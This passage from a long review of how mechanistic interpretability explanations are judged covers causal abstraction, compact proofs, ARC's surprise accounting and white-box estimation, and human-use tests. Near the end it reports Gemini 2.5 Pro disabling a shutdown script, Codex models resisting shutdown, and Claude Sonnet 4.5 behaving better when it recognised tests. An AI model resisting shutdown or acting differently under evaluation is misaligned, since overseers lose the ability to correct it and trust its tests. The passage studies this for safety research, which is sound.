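An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is good reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables as directions. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of such maps rose with the model's own ability, as one would hope. However, Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument, and the simple maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself.

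The restriction also needs a justification. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), intervention tests alone can't provide one, because the complicated maps pass them too. The justification has to come from a further view about what makes an explanation good.

Even a rotation can let a network pass the test for a step it doesn't compute. Suppose a layer holds only copies of a, b and c, and the next layer adds all three at once. We can describe the copies by three other quantities: a + b, b − a and c. Apart from scale, this is only a rotation. For the input (1, 2, 3), these quantities are 3, 1 and 3. If we change a + b to 10, its value for the input (4, 6, 9), and keep the other two fixed, the copies become 4.5, 5.5 and 3. The network outputs 13 and passes the test, even though it never adds a and b as a separate step.

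*Parasite Features* (2026) shows mathematically and experimentally that linear maps can link unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a somewhat more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Using only linear maps can also hide real variables, since a network may encode some in ways that no linear map can find. The paper therefore recommends harder tests along with more flexible maps when simple ones fail.

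### Simplicity and other virtues

A second reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. It would be strange to reject an entirely different account of a network because it has one more node, and in their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, borrow further criteria from the philosophy of science, which they call explanatory virtues. An explanation in mechanistic interpretability must first be valid, meaning that it describes causes and real parts of the model and makes predictions that could turn out false. Among valid explanations, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

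Simplicity can mean few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation. These measures can rank explanations differently, and researchers have not agreed on one.

Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to data collected after someone proposed it. The bracket explanation did well by this measure because it predicted mistakes on long lists. Drori's circuits and the alignment map from Sutter and colleagues did badly when the names changed.

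The physicist David Deutsch argues that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that no one can easily patch them to fit awkward facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a score:

score = log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers its score. For example, if adding an exception makes the explanation 10 bits longer and improves its fit by 3 bits, the score falls by 7. Requiring explanations to be hard to vary rules out those with exceptions that add more bits of length than they improve the fit. It doesn't guarantee a single best explanation, because a very different one may score equally well.

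Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to account for several facts together. If an explanation gives each of two events a probability of 1/2 but implies that they always happen together, the pair has a probability of 1/2, instead of the 1/4 it would have if they were independent. The explanation gets one bit of credit for this connection. They criticise research on circuits because researchers usually study circuits one at a time and give little attention to how they combine or share parts. They also value explanations that appeal to general laws, though the field has few such laws. They consider compact proofs the most promising way to evaluate explanations. By this standard, an explanation is better if it allows a shorter proof of a guarantee about the network.

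### Matching the steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's activations, for inputs from a stated distribution. Subtracting 113 is behaviourally faithful to the modular addition network but not explanatorily faithful.

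Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* but think layers are often the wrong units to compare. One network may do in a single layer what another does in two, and some circuits span several layers. They therefore ask for a match between components, which need not be layers. Someone must be able to use the explanation of each component to reconstruct what it computes, to within a chosen error ε. "It computes a mathematical function" is true of every component but fails this test because it doesn't help reconstruct any of them.

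Among the explanations that meet the chosen level of accuracy, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest total description. The total includes the bits needed to describe the parts and their connections, and the bits needed to relate the parts to concepts that a person understands. Splitting a component into smaller ones is worthwhile only if it removes at least as many bits from the description as it adds to the interpretation. A split that removes 1,000 bits of description helps if it adds 300 bits of interpretation, but if it adds 1,500, the network becomes harder to understand even though it is more compact.

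This is a better account of simplicity than counting nodes, because it explains why a zip file isn't a good summary of a book. But the effort of interpretation depends on what the reader already knows, and Gauderis and colleagues have no general way to measure it. They suggest that the measure of description length include expectations about what people find easy, such as sparse connections. Two readers with different training could still reasonably prefer different explanations.

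### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and they accept both. Interpretability researchers could likewise accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps them control it.

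This works well for explanations that give the same predictions for every input and intervention, but not for Drori's two pronoun rules, which agree only on sentences with one male and one female name. A researcher who accepted both rules would have no prediction for a sentence about Leo and Peter. The XOR results suggest that researchers often won't know whether two explanations differ in practice or only in theory until they test new inputs or interventions.

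### Can a short explanation be true of a large model?

The standard assumes that readable explanations exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that large models probably can't be explained by an algorithm short enough for a person to understand. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If so short a text captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. Hendrycks and Hiscott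 cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long before.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a summary keeps the common patterns and drops the rare cases, where many of the dangers are. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules, and recommend studying broad patterns of activity instead of single circuits. They also cite work from 2023 in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the question changed slightly.

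Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He accepts that current methods may be inadequate but sees this as a reason to look for better ones. He also concedes that interpretability has done little for safety so far. When GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, its developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, apparently without analysing circuits.

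The comparison with biology rebuts the claim that the task is hopeless, but not the argument about length. Biologists can experiment on a cell without a paragraph that explains all of it. They have a very large number of partial explanations, and researchers can expect no more than that for a large model. The toy successes don't refute Hendrycks and Hiscott either. The Clock is a short explanation of a network with many weights, but a pocket calculator can do the same sums with far less machinery, as their argument implies.

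Their argument is much weaker against explanations of single behaviours. A description of nine connections can explain how a network closes a quotation, even if no paragraph can explain the whole network. But it is hard to know whether such an explanation is complete, because another part of the network may take over in unusual cases, and ruling that out requires some knowledge of the rest of the network.

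Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even under more optimistic assumptions, they expect the circuits for such tasks to be enormous, and suggest that people may need automated systems to make sense of them. An explanation that only another AI system could follow would not be readable to people, though it might match every cause in the network.

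## Explanations judged by how well they predict the network

If we judge explanations by how well they predict a network, the better one lets someone derive the network's behaviour more accurately or with less computation. An engineer can learn how often the network will fail without reading the explanation, as long as a computer can work out the failure rate from it.

The best argument for the standard is that knowing a network's structure can help researchers estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in testing. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million test runs have a 99.9 percent chance of missing it. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that has done much of the work on this approach, gives an example in which a disaster requires three conditions at once, each of which holds for one input in a million.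 If researchers can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs, while waiting for the disaster itself would take about 10¹⁸.

### Proofs about 151 small transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried a strict version of the standard, in which the derivation must be a mathematical proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differed only in their random seed, and their accuracy averaged 99.92 percent.

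The transformers all use much the same algorithm. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. Given 10, 9, 9 and 9, the head puts about 53 percent of its attention on the 10 and the other 47 percent on the 9s, so the model still outputs 10.

Each proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy. It calculates the bound from the weights and argues that, for any weights, this calculation can't give a figure above the true accuracy. Nearly all of the proof's length is in the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations.

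The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler lists, made up of the original list's largest number, its last number and at most one other, it must be right on the original list too. For the list 7, 9, 4, 2, the simpler lists contain only 9, 2 and either 7 or 4, so the proof has to cover combinations of three numbers instead of four. Even shorter proofs avoid checking these combinations by considering parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about how they combine.

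| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider parts separately, with a correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Consider parts separately, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

A proof that assumes the worst about each part of a network separately can guarantee much less than the network achieves. Suppose two parts each add 0 or 10 to a score, and the same input number determines which one adds 10, so the total is always 10. A proof that considers the parts separately has to allow for a total of 0. The correction in the table moves whatever depends on the shared number from one part to the other before assuming the worst. This doubles the guarantee with almost no extra work, but it requires knowing which parts depend on which numbers.

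Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally used more understanding of the network. They measured how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, given the proof's assumptions about its structure. The count was about a billion for the proof that runs the network on every list, 16,000 for the one that checks combinations of three, and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter ones. They could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they also didn't fully understand the part of the network that does the copying.

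The guarantees also measured how faithful an explanation was. Several of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size. In networks where this assumption was more accurate, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees. The relationship was moderate, explaining 41 percent of the variation in the clearest case.

The researchers had worked out the algorithm before writing these proofs, so the proofs taught them nothing surprising about the networks. (Researchers later wrote similar proofs about networks that learn group operations, a family that includes modular addition.) A bigger problem is that small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's weight matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the guarantee became worthless, although the real errors had little effect. They suspect there is often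 no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If they are right, proofs about a network with dozens of layers would have to be very long or give very weak guarantees.

### Best guesses instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center funded this research but considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty to a problem about the digits of π. About a tenth of the known digits are zeros. Nobody has found a pattern that would change this further along, so a tenth is still the sensible estimate for later digits, even though nobody has proved that there is no such pattern.

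The Center calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation. It accounts for all the structure anyone has pointed out, assumes there is no more, and changes if someone finds more. For the transformers that find the largest number, the Center produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the proof about combinations of three, but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

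A heuristic explanation can be wrong if the search that produced it missed some of the network's structure. A proof avoids this problem because it covers even structure that nobody has noticed, including a hidden fault that someone planted. The Center accepts the risk of error and hopes that a thorough enough search will make the conclusions reliable.

### Surprise accounting

Heuristic explanations need a score that penalises both complicated explanations and inaccurate ones. The Center proposes surprise accounting:

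total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

It measures both terms in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. The first term counts how often the explanation relies on something that happens to be true. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is, given the explanation.

The Center illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, we give TRUE and FALSE equal odds, so each TRUE carries one bit of surprise and the total is 256 bits. Suppose we notice that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to state because it could have been an AND. An OR of two random inputs is TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only 0.415 bits of surprise, and the total, including the one bit for the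 explanation, falls to 107.25 bits.

A better explanation is that the lower half of the circuit is the negation of the upper half. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, and the NOT gates match up in a similar way. Checking this, together with the last gate, takes 23 yes-or-no observations. The output must then be TRUE, because either a statement or its negation is always true. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

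The Center judges whether 23 is low enough by comparing it with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Such a network may well contain a one-in-1,024 coincidence, so an explanation with a total of 10 bits leaves nothing more to account for. An explanation with a total of 200 bits would make the network's success a one-in-2²⁰⁰ fluke, which a search through 1,024 networks had almost no chance of finding, so there must be a better explanation. The circuit's designer filled in the upper half at random and derived the lower half from it, which fixed the 23 facts that the explanation cites.

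The Center therefore says that we fully understand a network when the total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into it. This definition also covers networks that memorise, since a lookup table is a good enough explanation of such a network if no other explanation has a lower total.

### Forty bits for ten weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center applied this test to trained networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One of the smallest reads two numbers in sequence and outputs the position of the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two neurons and ten weights. At each step, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the new number and both neurons' previous values, and replaces a negative result with zero.

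The algorithm is easiest to see in a perfect version that the Center built by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. When the inputs are 3 and then 5, the two neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. At the second number, one neuron computes 5 − 3 = 2, and the other computes 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The output weights turn the 2 and 0 into a score of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. For any two numbers, the neurons finally hold the two possible differences, with the negative one replaced by zero.

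The trained network does this only approximately. The difference between its two scores always has the form

a₀ × first number − a₁ × second number

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network is right if this is positive when the first number is larger and negative when the second is. If we plot every pair of numbers as a point on a plane, the plane divides into six regions, each with its own a₀ and a₁. In four of them, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger to be sure that the answer is right. The other two contain the line where the numbers are equal, and here a₀ and a₁ have to be almost the same. They agree to about one part in 2,048.

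This mismatch tilts the network's dividing line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. The network gives the wrong answer for points in the two slivers between the tilted line and the true one. Since the inputs come from a normal distribution, every direction is equally likely, so the expected error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle, 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to this. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match the precision of this short calculation.

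The surprise adds up as follows.

| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Two matches to one part in 2,048, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Surprise left over | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

The Center thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, and concludes that it fully understands the network. It didn't measure that optimisation separately, but reasoned that training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, which accounts for more than half of the 40 bits. This is reasonable for ten weights, but a larger network would require a better way to count the bits.

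### Readable features without an estimate

The next network in the series finds the second largest of three numbers with 32 weights, and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Checking every region separately would already take too many bits, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The Center used approximate symmetries in the weights to check fewer regions. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and the Center says it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure than it was about the ten-weight network.

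A third network, with 16 neurons and 432 weights, finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. The Center looked for and found some readable features in it. One neuron holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. A third holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Two more do the same but leave one particular earlier number out of the maximum. This helps with the task because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. The Center used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99 percent accurate.

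By the standard of readable algorithms, this is a respectable partial explanation, but nobody could derive the network's 95.3 percent accuracy from it. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that the Center could not untangle or match to neurons in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five readable neurons are also approximate, with larger errors for more complicated features. Testing the network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and the Center would call it a major breakthrough to match this by reasoning from the weights. Language models can do the same task easily, so understanding one completely presumably requires understanding something like this network.

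### The matching sampling principle

The Center's work now centres on a conjecture that such estimates are always possible. A mechanistic estimate is one that someone deduces from a network's weights, without treating a sample of its behaviour as typical of the rest. The matching sampling principle is roughly that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling. The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of their structure, which may be about as long as the weights themselves. In the time it takes to run the network N times, it has to estimate the network's average output with a squared error no larger than

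variance of the output / N

which is the expected squared error from N random samples.

This test has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the average. The Alignment Research Center closes it by splitting the input into two parts. Someone picks the first part at random after the explanation is complete, and the estimator has to give the average over the second part. There are too many possible first parts for the explanation to store an answer for each one.

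The argument for the principle is that if a network's average differs from a naive prediction by more than chance, some structure must cause the difference, and an explanation can point out that structure. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) say in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that blind checking should never beat choosing deliberately what to check. They admit that the conjecture is bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without running any games.

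The word "mechanistic" in the principle has no exact definition. The working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred sampled inputs, a sampling estimate of its average output would be near 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would count those hundred outputs and infer nothing about the rest. This would protect against a network that behaves well in tests because it recognises them.

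Without that definition, nobody can yet prove or refute the principle. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to replace it with a precise conjecture. The expected squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so adding up the errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … gives a sum that grows without limit. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors have a finite sum. Researchers or AI systems could then have searched for estimators with that property. On December 4, 2026, they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a close variant of the conjecture, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The original conjecture is very likely false too.

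The counterexample doesn't apply to the matching sampling principle, which requires only doing as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues count it as a small setback for the principle, but it leaves them without the formal test they wanted. Even a finite sum would have been an imperfect test, because some refined sampling methods achieve one without being mechanistic.

### Wide networks with random weights

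The Center's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. Wu and colleagues studied randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of fully connected layers. They estimated the networks' average output for normally distributed inputs without running the networks.

A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose its two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and its weights are 3 and 4. The weighted sum is then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, a standard formula gives its average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 21,000 runs for a typical error of 1 percent.

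In later layers the sums are only approximately normal, so the method also has to track how they differ from a normal distribution. It does this by carrying statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The simplest are means, variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order, which can involve three or more neurons at once, are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the sums are from one. These differences are small in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many small contributions.

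Wu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of layers, their method needs less computation than sampling if the network is wide enough, with a saving proportional to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and fairly high precision. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling, partly because nobody had optimised the code.

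It did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. Drawing 5,695 samples would nearly always produce no examples of such an event, giving an estimate of zero.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center's methods break down in deep networks, so it organised a public contest in 2026 to improve them. The machine-learning competition platform AIcrowd ran the contest. Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of random networks and estimated those networks' average outputs within a fixed budget of operations. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but the Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

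The first phase didn't support this. Its networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed on October 17, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give methods like the Center's a better chance. Wu and colleagues had conjectured that the error of their method depends on the ratio of depth to width. That ratio fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, which was also the ratio in their own successful experiments with four layers.

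The change worked, judging by the public leaderboard in September. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a solo entry that tracked cumulants. It was in about tenth place at the time and scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. Its squared error was also about 185 times lower than that of a simpler example the Center supplied, though the entry used more computation. The leaders scored even better but had not revealed their methods. These standings were provisional because the prizes depend on a final run with new networks.

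Neither phase shows what the best possible algorithm is. But the winning approach changed with the shape of the network, and sampling did better on the Center's own test in the first phase. Language models are deep as well as wide, so the second phase's result may not apply to them.

### From random networks to trained ones

Someone could accept all these results and still object that they cover only tiny or random networks, while the networks people worry about are large and have a lot of structure from training.

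The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. Cumulant methods work on random networks because only the simplest departures from a normal distribution matter. Training can make particular complicated departures important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones to track. An observer who followed training from the start could note each piece of structure as it appeared, instead of having to find it afterwards. The Center expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

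As for size, the Center replies that researchers who can't fully understand a few hundred weights are unlikely to fully understand billions. It thinks the field has spent too much effort on partial accounts of enormous models and too little on complete accounts of slightly complicated ones.

These are good reasons to study small and random networks, but the plan is incomplete. The method still fails on deep random networks, which are the base case, and in the 432-weight network, training quickly produces structure that nobody can yet turn into an estimate. Winer adds that the estimates so far assume inputs from a simple formula such as the normal distribution, whereas the inputs to ChatGPT are whatever people type, and that someone has to define the behaviour whose probability the method will estimate. The Center suggests that a group of language models could judge whether an output is catastrophic,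 but concedes that a more intelligent network might fool them.

### Derivations that nobody can follow

Another objection is that a derivation no person can follow may give the right number but no understanding. The Alignment Research Center expects the structures in trained networks to be too complex for people to fully understand. It imagines explanations in a formal language, as long and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, that an algorithm would read. The Center describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

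This answer avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that a paragraph can't capture terabytes of weights, because it doesn't require the explanation to be that short. It is also adequate for some purposes. An operator deciding whether to release a model could use a reliable estimate of its failure rate without knowing how the estimate was derived. Developers might also use such estimates to make failures rarer, by adjusting the weights to lower the estimated loss. Wu and colleagues did this with a small network that learned to imitate another, although ordinary training was slightly more efficient. People who need to understand the network themselves apply a different standard.

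But an estimator that nobody understands is harder to trust on a new kind of network. 504aldo directed the language model Claude, which wrote all the code for the contest entry. One of the entry's largest improvements halved the error by replacing part of a compute-heavy fourth-order calculation with a multiple of the covariances. 504aldo chose a different multiple for each layer by fitting them to eight networks. The only explanation for why this works is one that Claude suggested, and nobody has checked it. The shortcut also assumes that other networks resemble those eight, which Winer's rule seems to forbid. It also worked on the contest's public test networks, but those were random networks of the same width and depth.

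## Explanations judged by what people can do with them

An engineer who has to find out why a model fails needs an explanation that a person can use, not just an estimate of how often the model fails. Researchers can test an explanation by giving it to people and measuring what they can then do that they couldn't do before.

By this standard, whether an algorithm is interpretable depends on who is reading the explanation and what they want to do with it. The Clock is a clear explanation only to a reader who remembers some trigonometry. The false account in which the network subtracts 113 is good enough for predicting the network's answers, but not for changing its weights.

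An explanation of a network can be judged by whether it helps people predict the network's outputs, learn something new from it, or fix and monitor it better than they could without the explanation. The case for this standard is that researchers can test explanations by experiment instead of arguing about them. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations of one tiny XOR network and could not choose between them using intervention tests. An experiment with users could at least show which ones help.

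### Predicting the outputs

In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton used "simulatability" for a demanding form of the prediction test, in which a person must be able to work through every calculation from the input and the model's weights in a reasonable time. Size then matters more than the kind of model. A network with ten weights passes, but a decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions) fails once it has thousands of branches.

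In a looser version, the person gets an explanation instead of the weights and predicts the network's outputs. Their predictions need to be compared with those of people who have no explanation, because if a network is right 95 percent of the time, anyone who knows the subject can predict 95 percent of its outputs by working out the right answers. The informative questions are the ones the network gets wrong. The explanation of the bracket-closing circuit should do well on these, because a reader could use it to predict mistakes on long lists.

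Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show how much the comparison matters, although their users were language models, not people. They examined two methods in which one language model puts another's activations into words. A typical task was to name a country's currency from the activations that the country's name had produced. With Llama 3, the better method was right 64 percent of the time on average, and so was the same model when it was given only the original text and the question. With Ministral, the text alone did better, by 68 percent to 61. The answers were often correct, but they gave no information about the network that wasn't already available from its input.

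Even with a proper comparison, a false explanation that happens to give the right outputs, such as subtracting 113, would get a perfect score on the looser test.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

Learning from a network is different, because the person may learn something that nobody knew before. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person.

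They looked for concepts that lead to a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching through many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and compared it with worse ones from the same search. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations, and required that

v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in the worse line)

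at each step they compared. The product measures how strongly the concept is present. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met these conditions, they preferred those with few nonzero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

Most such directions wouldn't help a chess player, so the researchers filtered them twice. They showed example positions to another AI system that didn't have the concept and checked whether it got better at similar positions. A random direction produced no improvement. They also kept only concepts containing information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

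In one of the resulting positions, most players would keep attacking Black's weakened king with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This eases the attack and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues tested four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. They measured how well the grandmasters found the right moves in positions that involved a concept, showed them AlphaZero's moves in examples of that concept, and measured again. The results suggest that the grandmasters got better at finding the same moves as AlphaZero. Their comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans.

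Four players is a very small sample, and practice alone could explain part of an improvement between two tests. Matching AlphaZero's moves is also limited evidence of understanding, because a grandmaster who noticed that the answer was usually a quiet, odd-looking move would do better without understanding why it was right. But the filtering makes it less likely that the examples taught nothing in particular. This is also a harder test than most explanations of networks face, since an explanation that is merely pleasant to read would not help anyone find the queen move.

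### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition. Schut and colleagues say the concept behind the queen move roughly involves manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it. They think that in other fields, passing on knowledge found only in machines may require new language.

The main argument of *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) is that people may need new words for the concepts machines use. If so, a researcher who finds no human concept that matches some part of a network hasn't shown that the part is uninterpretable. People may just lack the vocabulary for it, and vocabulary can grow. A beginner at chess, for instance, has no word for a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, but learns it from a couple of examples.

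This weakens the claim that networks are beyond explanation because they don't think in our terms, but it doesn't show that people can learn every machine concept. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were teachable, then taught them to some of the best chess players alive. Other concepts might require so many examples, or so many other new concepts, that nobody could learn them in a lifetime. People might also use a new word for something different from what the network represents, so somebody still has to test whether the two match.

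### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Many researchers want explanations to help make AI systems safer. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, earlier led the study that recovered the Clock.

The DeepMind team was disappointed with what the ambitious approach had achieved, both in its own work and in other people's. Sparse autoencoders left persistent errors, and backup pathways made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so there is far more to explain than a single pass through the network. But the models had also become much more interesting to study, because they now did things that had previously been hypothetical, such as behaving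 better when they recognised a test.

The team now starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for safety, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. In this example, the task could be to suppress the behaviour in a current model that acts differently when it recognises a test. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal.

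The team tries the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. A complicated method is worth using only if it works better than these. The team learned this from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. For months it improved the autoencoders' reconstruction scores without finding out whether the autoencoders were useful. Its prediction that classifiers built on them would handle unfamiliar data better turned out to be mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but that much cruder techniques work better for detecting or changing a known concept.

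In one of the team's own cases, the researchers explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They predicted that a clearer prompt would stop this behaviour. When they wrote that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

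That explanation is about a sentence long, and it passed tests of prediction and repair. It may not apply to other models, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

The team's main example of success with internals comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had misbehaved in 0 percent of the tests, partly because it was good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a contrasting prompt, then subtracted the difference (a steering vector) from its activations as it ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single subtraction, and the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

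The result was useful, but the DeepMind team notes that the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't believe this happened, though the 8 percent figure can't rule it out.

### Putting activations into words

An explanation can persuade people without being true, and a method can improve a measured result without adding to anyone's understanding. Critics have made both complaints about natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026.

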